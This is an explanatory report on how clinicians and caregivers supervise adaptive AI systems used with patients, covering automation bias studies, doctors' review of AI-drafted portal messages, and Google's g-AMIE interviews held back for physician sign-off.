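# How clinicians and caregivers supervise adaptive AI feedback systems used with patients

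## What adaptive feedback systems do and what their supervisors are for

An adaptive feedback system is software or a device that collects data from a patient and uses it to change what it tells the patient or does for them. Some of these systems send messages about exercise or smoking, some hold conversations, and some set the dose of a drug. The supervisor is the clinician, trial staff member, care worker or relative whose task is to notice and correct what the system gets wrong. This task can range from reading every message before a patient sees it to being in the house when an alarm sounds.

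### The feedback cycle

All these systems repeat the same cycle of collecting data, deciding what to do, giving feedback, observing the patient's response and adjusting the next action.

Researchers who build phone programs of this type call them just-in-time adaptive interventions. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes their parts using an example from MARS, a study of people giving up smoking. Every two hours during the waking day, the program reaches a decision point, where it applies if-then rules to the participant's self-reported stress to select an easy self-control exercise, a more demanding one, or no prompt. The researchers then look at whether the participant used such exercises in the past hour (the short-term result) and whether they went seven days in a row without smoking by week 12 (the long-term result).

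Some adaptive programs make decisions too often for a nurse to approve each one. In the studies gathered by *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Behavior Change in Physiological Health Outcomes*, a systematic review, 11 programs had a decision point every minute, and only 11 had between one and several a day. One decision a minute over a 16-hour day makes 960 for a single patient, even if the program sends nothing at most of them.

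The cycle runs more slowly for Ruth, an invented 63-year-old patient with type 2 diabetes. Like the app in *Exploring the Acceptance of Just-in-Time Adaptive Lifestyle Support*, hers sends her a short questionnaire once or twice a day, uses if-then rules to match her answers to prepared messages, and picks at random among those that fit. Ruth's version also counts her steps, and a practice nurse receives a summary each Sunday.

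On Monday Ruth reports that rain will keep her from walking. The app suggests indoor exercise, and her step count stays steady. On Tuesday she reports stress, and the app suggests short walks, which she takes. On Wednesday she ignores the questionnaires, so the app sends a general message instead. On Thursday new shoes give her a blister, and her steps drop from 4,000 to 1,100. The questionnaire has no question about feet, so she ticks "low motivation" as the nearest answer. The app encourages her to walk for ten minutes after lunch, and she does. The same thing happens on Friday. On Saturday, after two poor days, the app lowers her step goal. On Sunday the nurse's summary shows a dip in activity and no warnings.

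Every rule worked as its designers intended, but the app prompted Ruth to walk for two days while she had a blister. Diabetes can dull feeling in the feet and slow healing, so someone needs to look at a blister, and the app had no information about hers. A supervisor is there largely to supply such facts, but the nurse had little chance to do so with only one summary a week.

### Four ways a system can change

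The nurse would have to check different things depending on how the app adapts. Ruth's app applies fixed rules to new data, so its messages vary from day to day although nobody changes the program. Most just-in-time interventions work this way, according to *Applying the Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention Framework to the Development of Gambling Interventions*. The program it describes measures a person's craving, confidence and expectations of gambling, and compares each with a cut-off. A supervisor can read such rules in full before the first patient starts and test them on made-up cases, because the same answers always lead to the same group of messages. After that, the supervisor has to find the patients whom the rules do not fit.

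Other systems keep learning. As results come in, they revise their policy, which is the rule an algorithm uses to choose its next action based on what it knows about a patient. If Ruth's app had been able to learn, it might have found that she walks more after a firm message and sent firmer ones on the day of the blister. Some of these algorithms learn by trial and error, which *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) calls potentially risky or unethical in medicine, since the trials are carried out on patients. Because the policy changes, a supervisor's check in March no longer describes the system in June. *Redefining intelligence*, a paper on how health professionals work with algorithms, draws on research from other fields to argue that such continual adjustment hinders human oversight. The supervisor needs limits that the policy cannot cross, a dated record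 of each revision, and regular reviews of what the policy tends to do and to which patients.

A system that generates text has no rulebook for a supervisor to read. A language model writes a new reply each time, usually with some randomness in the wording, so the same question can get different answers, and approving one message doesn't cover later ones. Errors can also be hard to spot. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* that AI-written clinical documents can be readable and coherent even when they omit or invent information. A supervisor must either read everything or accept that some messages go out unread. If the supervisor reads everything, the system may save less work than hoped. Sánchez (2026) suggests in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, that checking a fluent diagnostic conclusion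 takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided, though he offers this as an untested hypothesis.

Finally, the vendor can install a new version. Ruth and her nurse would see the same icon on the screen and might not know that anything had changed. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* argues that clinicians cannot inspect a system's training data, modify its updates or detect on their own that current patients have come to differ from those it was trained on. It therefore makes developers responsible for validating updates, and health care organisations responsible for evaluating the system locally and monitoring it. The nurse's remaining job is to know the date of the update and to stop relying on her experience of the old version until someone has rerun the test cases.

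One product can change in all four ways. A chatbot, for example, might have fixed crisis rules, a learned schedule for its prompts, generated replies and monthly updates. Supervision that suits one of these can miss a fault in another.

### The supervisor's jobs

Some supervision happens before any patient uses the system. According to *Cyberism Perception–Interaction Layer*, a paper on AI-based sensing, this stage includes setting operating limits and choosing which outputs need a person's confirmation. In Ruth's case, it would have been enough to require the system to ask about pain after a sudden drop in steps, before sending any prompt to walk.

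Once the system is running, a supervisor may review each output and accept, edit or reject it. The strictest arrangement is approval before delivery, in which nothing reaches the patient until a person has accepted or edited it. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a scoping review, notes that a required sign-off records that a checkpoint took place but doesn't show that the reviewer had the information, time or power to change anything.

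Watching is a looser form of supervision. The supervisor follows a dashboard or a stream of conversations and steps in when something looks wrong. If the system takes several steps by itself, the supervisor needs to see more than its latest message. *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* lists the system's current state, what it has already done, what it will do next and the conditions for escalation (passing the patient or the decision to a person). Answering alerts is narrower still, because the supervisor looks only at what the system flags.

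Any of these jobs may end in an override, a decision to reject, change or stop what the system does. Overriding a system can add work and legal risk for the clinician. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she overrides the tool, she must document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be liable for the delay if the tool was right. Accepting the output may lead to an unnecessary biopsy for the patient.

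Auditing happens afterwards, when someone reads a sample of past outputs or compares results across many patients. An audit can expose a pattern that no single case reveals, but it comes too late for the patient whose message was wrong. The nursing review therefore classifies later scoring as validation, separate from real-time oversight.

Two terms describe how closely people supervise these systems. Human-in-the-loop means a person reviews every output, before or soon after it reaches the patient. Human-on-the-loop means the system acts by itself while people watch alerts, samples and overall quality, and can step in. The literature uses both terms loosely. *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* also applies the first to experts who label training data years before any patient is involved, and *Implementation Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence Translation Into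 Health Care Practice* treats the two as near-synonyms for human oversight. Readers can therefore tell little about how a product with "a human in the loop" is supervised unless they know what that person reviews and when.

### Why supervisors miss errors

W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks regulators rely too heavily on the human in the loop. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports his objection that this approach requires individual clinicians to handle each recommendation safely and effectively. Psychology gives several reasons to doubt that clinicians can do this.

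Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Sánchez thinks the clearest estimate of it comes from an experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) to categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. Each image came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, though no such system existed. The suggestions were correct for all of the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

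| Readers | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced readers were the most likely to be influenced into choosing a category higher than the true one. It is unclear how much experience protects against such errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with nine readers, false alarms from an AI tool cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable from 63.3%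 to 23.3%, while the very experienced readers' share did not change.

The mammogram figures apply only partly to patient feedback. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no reading affected a patient. A radiologist also sees the whole image and chooses the one correct category, whereas a message to Ruth may have several acceptable versions, and the evidence against it (the blister) may not be on the nurse's screen. But a feedback system acts repeatedly, so a nurse who misses an error on Thursday gets another chance on Friday, and Ruth herself can object. Relatives, who supervise some systems at home, have no training comparable to the radiologists'. An answer already on the screen does seem to sway reviewers in both settings. Sánchez describes a trial closer to written feedback, in which 44 doctors, all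 with 20 hours of AI training, worked through six cases with suggestions from a language model. Despite the training, those who received deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show how much the training helped.

Supervisors of a good system see errors much less often than the readers in Dratsch's experiment did, so the vigilance decrement matters more. This is the decline in people's ability to spot rare events the longer they watch for them. If one message in 500 is harmful and a nurse reads 100 a day, she will see about one harmful message in a five-day week, among hundreds of harmless ones. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychologist Robert Levenson remarks that people trust a human in the loop to protect them even though humans struggle with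 fatigue and sustained attention. According to RSNA's account, the radiologists in the Dratsch experiment read faster as the session went on. They may have been improving with practice or taking less care, and reading times alone cannot show which.

Alerts should save people from having to keep watch, but they also cause alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving many that needed no action. Sánchez reports on a model that hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In a check on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false, so staff had to answer roughly eight to find one real case. The check didn't measure how staff reacted, but that many false alerts would likely cause fatigue. The model also missed two thirds of the sepsis episodes, and clinicians who saw its alerts one patient at a time could not have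 known this.

Clinicians can miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, in which 10 readers examined 60 cases, first unaided and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. When the tool failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. When it marked something harmless, they were better at dismissing it than they had been unaided. The study was small, and its test set deliberately included many AI errors. It still bears directly on human-on-the-loop supervision, in which people mostly look when the system alerts them. Ruth's nurse was supervising this way and had a summary with no warnings in it.

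### What effective supervision needs, and how to measure it

If attention fails in such regular ways, telling supervisors to be careful will not help much. A 2026 commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, which Duke Health's *Comment* summarises, lists four conditions for effective oversight. The clinician must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. Ruth's nurse would have to know that the app never asks about feet, have a few minutes during the week to review Ruth's record, be allowed to suspend the walking prompts, and have a button or phone number that stops them before the next one goes out.

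Atiku and colleagues treat the four conditions as interlocking, so a shortfall in one can be enough to defeat the check. They add that the conditions have to be judged for a particular task, since the time needed to check one letter may be far too short for forty. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* gives a similar list and adds that the clinician must be able to carry on safely when the system is unavailable, which requires a fallback procedure fixed in advance. These arguments concern what oversight requires and do not establish how many errors a supervisor catches once all the conditions are met.

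One measure of supervision is the detection rate, the share of the system's errors that the supervisor notices and corrects. If 20 of 1,000 messages are wrong and a nurse corrects 12 of them, her detection rate is 60%. If she also changes 30 messages that were fine, those changes are false alarms, which take time and may make the advice worse. The total number of errors is unknown unless a second person reviews the messages independently or someone plants errors on purpose. *From model failure to system harm* recommends planting errors, both by giving incorrect advice and by selectively withholding advice. Counting overrides is much easier but less informative, because a low count can mean either that the system is excellent or that the supervisor has stopped reading.

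Time to intervention is the time between an error and its correction. A week may be soon enough to fix a badly worded tip about vegetables, but a wrong insulin dose may have to be corrected within minutes. The last measure is patient outcomes with and without the supervisor. It is needed because a nurse could catch nine errors in ten, quickly and with few false alarms, and still leave her patients no healthier if nearly all those errors were harmless. Hank Greely, another contributor to the American Academy's collection, would require a human in mental health care until solid evidence shows that patients do as well without one. He accepts that they might do better without one in some circumstances, but only comparing the two arrangements can show whether they do.

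## Doctors approving AI-written messages to patients

At many American clinics, doctors approve AI-written messages before they are sent to patients, which is the strictest form of supervision. The messages go through patient portals, the secure websites and apps where patients write to their doctors between visits. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, published by Medical Economics, reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with clinicians' inboxes.

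### From the patient's message to the reply

Suppose Ruth, the invented patient whose walking app had no information about her blister, writes to her clinic that the blister has started to weep. The portal passes her message to a language model along with parts of her medical record. At Stanford Health Care, the information available to the system includes the patient's name, the department, the last clinical note and the earlier messages in the thread, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025). The model drafts a reply, which appears below Ruth's message in the clinician's inbox. The clinician can use this draft or write a reply from scratch, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025). A clinician who uses the draft can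 edit it first or send it unchanged.

Ruth's doctor has to check that the draft is accurate and that nothing is missing. Advice to keep the blister clean and covered would be accurate, but a patient with diabetes and a weeping blister also needs someone to ask about redness, fever and loss of feeling, and probably to look at the foot. The doctor would have to think of this without any prompt from the draft.

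### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors review AI-drafted messages in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, published in npj Digital Medicine. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave each of them 18 patient messages with AI-generated drafts to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled a medication's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood, as a stomach bug. The researchers then checked whether each physician's edits had removed the error before the message was "sent".

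The following results come from summaries of the paper in Medical Economics, epocrates and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Physicians who left a given error uncorrected | 13 to 15 of 20 |
| Physicians who sent a given erroneous draft with no edits at all | 7 to 9 of 20 (35–45%) |
| Average share of the erroneous drafts that a physician missed | 66.6% |
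| Physicians who corrected all four errors | 1 of 20 |

For every error, then, at least four physicians edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as a sign of careful review would have counted these drafts as carefully reviewed. Fifteen of the 20 physicians missed the error in the ketoacidosis draft, perhaps because its general advice about stomach viruses would have been sensible for a different child. But at least 13 also missed the misspelled drug name, which was visible on the screen.

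Afterwards, 75% of the physicians said the drafts were safe to use, 70% said they were accurate and 90% said they trusted them. Since only one physician had corrected every error, at least 14 of the 15 who thought the drafts safe had just sent a message containing a mistake. Ordinary practice might not correct their impression, because doctors don't know about the errors they overlook. Biro and colleagues suspect that the vigilance decrement played a part, since most of the drafts were sound. Medical Economics also lists automation bias and burnout as possible causes.

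### How many errors get through

If drafts contain errors at rate *e* and doctors catch a share *c* of them, patients receive errors at the rate *e*(1 − *c*). The simulation puts *c* at about one third, but it can't be used to estimate *e* because the researchers chose how many errors to plant.

The value of *e* has to be assumed, and 7% is a reasonable one to try. In a simulated oncology study included in Hu and colleagues' review, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for 100 invented messages carried a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, 70 out of 1,000 drafts would contain a serious error, and doctors would correct 23 and send 47, so about 4.7% of messages written from drafts (0.07 × 2/3) would reach patients with a serious error. The true number could be far lower in a clinic that gets simpler questions or uses a newer model.

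The detection rate could also be higher than one third. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A detection rate of roughly 88% would leave 8 or 9 serious errors in 1,000 drafts instead of 47. Speech-recognition errors are probably easier to catch, since many produce a word that makes no sense in its sentence. According to the same review, omissions are harder to find because the reader has to notice what is missing.

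If doctors catch only a third of serious errors, a better model would help patients more than the doctor's check does. If the share of drafts with serious errors fell from 7% to 0.7%, patients would receive only 7 such drafts per 1,000, even if doctors became complacent and caught none. But a model can improve without getting many more facts right. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared drafts from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, with drafts from two models that a hospital ran itself. Clinicians who read replies to 51 messages preferred the drafts from the hospital's models and expected to edit them less. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy and smaller for correctness.

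The formula also leaves out the mistakes doctors make when they write without help. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine eye surgeons in India answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three surgeons answered each question: one wrote from scratch, one edited a draft from GPT-4o, and one told the model what to change. Colleagues who didn't know how the answers were produced rated those written from scratch as harmful 14 times, the edited drafts 7 times and the drafts revised by instruction 5 times. The surgeons' own answers were also shorter, averaging about 90 characters compared with 335 for the edited drafts. So patients may be better off with AI drafts and imperfect review than with hurried replies from their doctors.

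### Real drafts in working clinics

A simulation with planted errors could exaggerate the problem. Four of the 18 drafts were faulty, or 22%, which is three times the rate assumed above. The patients were fictitious, so a missed error could not harm anyone, and the doctors could not draw on memories of earlier visits. Sánchez gives similar reasons for not applying the results of the mammogram experiment directly to practice.

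Doctors might catch more or fewer errors in practice than in the study. A doctor who knows the child and is worried about her may well read more closely than a study volunteer. But frequent errors should make a reader more suspicious, so the rarer errors in a real inbox could be harder to catch than the planted ones. The study also had only 20 physicians and four errors, too few to estimate the detection rate precisely in either setting.

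The simulation and the clinic differ most in how many drafts doctors use. In the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used 12% of 21,323 drafts in one health system and an average of 20% in another, where the model wrote 9,621 drafts. In a third pilot, use rose from 17.5% at first to 35.8% later, after nurses had joined. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also finds that clinicians in real-world pilots used few drafts, and that drafts almost always needed editing before they were sent.

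When a doctor discards a draft, its errors don't reach the patient, even if the doctor didn't notice them. If doctors use 200 of 1,000 drafts, and 7% of those 200 contain a serious error, they have 14 errors to catch and about 9 reach patients. If they used all 1,000 drafts, about 47 would.

Doctors also seem to choose the better drafts. Chen and colleagues used a language model to look for errors in 1,570 real drafts from Stanford, 132 of which clinicians had used. It found an average of 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. Wrong names, data from another patient's chart and incomplete answers made up a smaller share of the errors in the used drafts. Some subtle clinical errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care, made up a slightly larger share. A busy reader might be expected to catch obvious errors and miss subtle ones, but the used drafts contained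 only 36 errors in all, so differences of about one percentage point may reflect only one or two cases.

Chen and colleagues counted errors in the Stanford drafts but did not report how many the clinicians removed before sending, so the data don't include a detection rate. A physician who reviewed 100 of the drafts found errors in 57, but the researchers had deliberately included many that a program had flagged, so this isn't the error rate for ordinary drafts.

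The objection therefore holds for the number of harmful messages, which the simulation would overstate for a clinic that discards most of its drafts. The objection is weaker for the detection rate, because nobody has shown that doctors catch more of the errors in the drafts they use. Discarding drafts will also offer less protection as drafts improve and doctors use more of them.

### Why careful review can cancel the time saved

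Clinics adopted AI-written drafts largely to relieve doctors of a growing number of messages, so it matters how much editing the drafts need. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate this at Dartmouth in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* They collected 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care clinicians at a rural health system. They used about 144,000 of these to train models and 700 messages, some partly synthetic, to test the drafts.

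In these tests, a judging model rather than a doctor estimated how much editing each draft needed. It compared the draft sentence by sentence with a clinician's reply to the same message and worked out what the clinician would have to add and delete to turn the draft into that reply. With the best prompt, drafts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained 43% of the clinician's reply, but only 20% of their text was worth keeping, so a doctor would have had to delete the other 80% and write the missing 57% of the reply. The researchers combined the two figures into a score of 0.26, which they interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

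Much of the editing behind this low score reflects differences in how competent doctors write. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the score was 0.24. A low score therefore doesn't mean that the parts of the draft the doctor changed were wrong.

Some differences were clinically important, though. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while small models without special training or prompts did so in 2%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of their replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who was taking a drug for acid reflux and was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

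Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, says that physicians he works with save about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. He thinks writing from scratch may be quicker if a doctor has to change 75% of a draft, and he guesses that the benefit is substantial only when less than 30% has to be changed. The Dartmouth team has not yet measured how long editing takes.

In a study by Sharma and colleagues, surgeons took 52 seconds on average to write an answer from scratch and 28 seconds when they had a draft to edit directly. But they edited only 34 of the 144 drafts, and those took 50 seconds each, almost as long as writing from scratch. The drafts they left unchanged must therefore have taken about 21 seconds each and accounted for nearly all the time saved. Spending another 24 seconds checking each draft would have eliminated the saving.

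Doctors also approve some advice that they would not have given themselves. One surgeon tells his own patients to wait two weeks before washing their heads, but he left a recommendation of one week in a draft because it was "not completely wrong". This saves time and may do no harm, but the patient gets the model's advice with the doctor's approval.

Studies in live clinics have found similar results. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, with 162 clinicians, the time spent reading and writing messages did not change. In another, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. Clinicians in the first pilot did report a lighter workload and less exhaustion, perhaps because editing a draft is less tiring than writing from scratch.

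### Screens that help doctors check

Putting the evidence beside the text may help when doctors take too long to check AI-written drafts. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a page for reports that tell patients with long-term conditions how well they are keeping to their treatment. A language model drafts each section to cover what happened, why it matters and what to do next, in that order. Charts of the patient's readings appear beside the sentences they support, and the physician edits the text in place before approving it. The system also labels each case as urgent, needing attention or stable. If a patient has missed an essential task, such as a daily blood pressure check, a fixed rule makes the case urgent regardless of the model's output.

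Three physicians tried the page on 24 cases, 14 of them urgent. After each case they scored the draft on 12 questions from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as good as their usual manual reports. The average was 4.86. They estimated that they had changed 8.3% of the content, and they noted one minor safety concern and no critical ones. Their average score for time saved was 4.79, so they felt they had saved none, although nobody timed them against manual work. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to doctors' responsibility for the report, which requires them to check it fully however good the draft is.

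Zhang and colleagues planted no errors in the pilot's drafts and reported no independent search for errors the physicians had missed. The low number of edits could therefore mean either that the drafts were good or that the physicians overlooked errors, as most physicians in Biro's study did.

Evidence beside a claim helps only if it supports the claim. Zhang's design shows charts of the patient's own readings, but a language model can also supply quotations as evidence. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested such quotations and found that they fully supported between 33.8% and 79.0% of the clinical claims they accompanied, depending on the model. A doctor who sees a quotation beside a claim but doesn't read it could easily become falsely confident in the claim.

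Another approach is to highlight the sentences most likely to be wrong. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tried this on AI-written medical summaries, which raise similar problems to messages. A language model scores how well the source document supports each sentence of the summary, and the program flags sentences that score below a cut-off. The researchers set the cut-off using documents whose errors a stronger model has labelled. A cut-off is acceptable if (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the chosen risk, where *n* is the number of these documents and *k* is the number that still contain an unsupported sentence without a flag. With 99 documents and a limit of 15%, *k* can be at most 14. The guarantee holds on average across documents like those used to set the cut-off, not for any particular patient's summary. A related procedure marks important sentences in the source that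 the summary seems to have left out.

Three clinicians then carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with flags. Without flags, they found 50.4% of the omissions. With flags, either the clinician or the program found 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer. The share that the clinicians found themselves rose only to 60.3%, which could be due to chance. They edited flagged and unflagged false sentences at similar rates, and an automated check of the finished summaries showed that omissions fell by similar amounts with and without flags. The program showed the clinicians more omissions, but there was no sign that they corrected more of them. Flags also lose their value when there are too many, and on long documents the program had to mark between 62% and 72% of the source sentences to stay within the limit.

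Chen and colleagues' error-finding model could add another safeguard by checking drafts before doctors see them. It uses up to five earlier replies to similar messages, from the same physician and department where possible, to assess whether a draft is wrong or incomplete. It found 59 of the 102 errors that a physician had labelled in 100 drafts, compared with 30 without the earlier replies. It often missed violations of clinic procedures, some of which staff know but have never written down.

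If such a checker removed 58% of errors and doctors then caught a third of the rest, the assumed 7% of drafts with serious errors would fall to about 2% of messages. This estimate is optimistic because the errors the checker misses may also be the hardest for doctors to see. The physician also judged more than half of the checker's error labels to be wrong, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on stored messages. How doctors would respond to its warnings after a few weeks of false alarms is unknown.

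## AI medical interviews with advice held back until a doctor signs off

A doctor checking a drafted reply can compare it with what the patient wrote, but when an AI system interviews the patient, its questions determine which facts the doctor sees. In July 2025, Google researchers proposed a way to supervise such interviews, called asynchronous oversight (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, 2025). The AI questions the patient on its own but may not give advice about that patient's case. A doctor later reads the results, corrects them and decides what to tell the patient.

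A doctor approves the AI's advice before the patient receives it, but the AI's questions reach the patient unreviewed. The doctor doesn't have to be free while the patient is chatting, so the number of interviews no longer depends on how many doctors are on duty.

### From the interview to the doctor's decision

g-AMIE is a restricted version of Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). It starts by taking a general medical history, choosing each question using a running summary of the patient's answers. Once it has enough information for a list of possible diagnoses, it asks narrower questions to tell them apart. It then gives the patient a summary, invites them to correct it or add to it, and explains that a doctor will review the conversation.

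A separate program, the guardrail, checks each reply before the patient sees it. It looks for "individualized medical advice", which Vedadi and colleagues define as a diagnosis or recommendation specific to the patient's situation. The recommendation could be for a drug, a test, a referral or a change of habits. If the guardrail finds any such advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts so that the patient isn't kept waiting.

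People disagree about what counts as advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE dialogues and agreed on about 80% of them. The researchers combined the labels of the two students who agreed most, and the guardrail matched the combined labels about 96% of the time. At 13 turns per dialogue, a 4% error rate means about one wrong judgement in every two dialogues. But some of these errors would be false alarms, and the interviewing model has its own instructions to avoid giving advice.

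After the interview, g-AMIE writes a SOAP note, a standard medical format that covers what the patient reports (subjective), measurements and test results (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient. The doctor sees the transcript, the note and the message side by side on a page that the researchers designed with 10 physicians. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

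### Sixty cases played by actors

Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 scripted cases by text chat. The actors went through each case once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants can diagnose and treat patients, often under a doctor's oversight. The 20 physicians and 20 other clinicians had to hold back advice, as g-AMIE did, and write their own notes and messages.

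Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, were the overseeing doctors. They did not know who had conducted each interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Nineteen more physicians, who could see the scripts' correct answers, then rated the results.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
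|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews rated free of individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Scripted "red flag" symptoms covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message sent by the overseeing doctor, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Good overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

One physician rated each interview for whether it contained advice. Six of g-AMIE's 60 interviews were not rated free of advice, but none was rated as definitely containing it, while 15% of the early-career physicians' interviews were. Before the overseeing doctor had seen the plan, one of these physicians told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication to have blood tests because her dose needed adjusting.

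The table doesn't show how g-AMIE compares with clinicians in their normal work. Physicians usually give advice as they go, and those in the study had no training in withholding it or in taking a history by typing. The diagnosis scores also come from a Gemini model, and g-AMIE runs on Gemini, although the independent physicians rated its diagnoses higher too.

Using actors let the researchers compare three interviews about the same illness, for which the right answer was known. But the actors had learned their symptoms from a script, whereas real patients may forget things, play them down or stop replying. The cases weren't typical of a clinic's patients either, because the researchers included harder conditions so that oversight would matter.

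Overseeing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. Doctors usually talk to patients rather than type, so the time saved compared with an ordinary appointment is unknown. The estimate also leaves out time for any follow-up consultation. Reviewing g-AMIE's long notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, and doctors described editing them as mentally demanding.

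### Whether the doctors' edits helped

The doctors saw clinically important reasons to edit half of g-AMIE's plans, often to add a test or direct the patient to more urgent care. But the independent physicians judged that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases (6.7%) and made them worse in 13. Edits improved the diagnoses more often when a human had conducted the interview, in 20% of the early-career physicians' cases and 16.7% of the other clinicians' cases.

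Part of this difference is expected, since a good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than a poor one. Changes to the plan tended to weaken g-AMIE's choice of tests, which was already good, and to improve its follow-up arrangements.

The independent physicians also assessed the overseeing doctor's decisions. They considered the decision appropriate in 30 of g-AMIE's 60 cases (50%). In 26 others they thought the doctor had not edited the message appropriately, and in the remaining 4 they thought there was too little information. They considered the decision appropriate even less often in the two clinician groups' cases, at 40.0% and 28.3%.

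Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the overseeing doctors and the physician raters may have wanted different things from a note. Some overseeing doctors cut g-AMIE's reasoning to shorten the note or reworded it with billing in mind, and a rater looking for a complete diagnosis could judge that either change made the note worse. The overseeing doctors had no training in this kind of review, and more practice might improve their edits.

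Even so, the results suggest that doctors can introduce errors when they review drafts. The formula for AI-written messages, *e*(1 − *c*), assumes that they only remove them. If doctors also introduce errors into a share *d* of the correct drafts, the final error rate is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*d*, and review reduces errors only when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*d*.

g-AMIE's first-ranked diagnosis was wrong in 11 of 60 cases, or about 18%. Suppose doctors corrected a third of these, the detection rate in Biro's experiment with planted errors. Review would then do more harm than good if they spoiled more than about 7.5% of the correct diagnoses. If the AI were wrong only 1% of the time, spoiling one correct diagnosis in 300 would be enough to cancel the benefit. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, so a doctor who prevents one death while making several notes slightly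 worse would still be worth having.

### What the interview left out

A doctor who did not take the history may also struggle to notice what is missing from it. If the AI never asks Ruth, the hypothetical patient with diabetes and a blister, whether she has lost feeling in her foot, her doctor won't find the answer in the transcript. The transcript does help with mistakes in the note. About 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details, a similar rate to the clinicians', and the overseeing doctors were consistently able to correct them.

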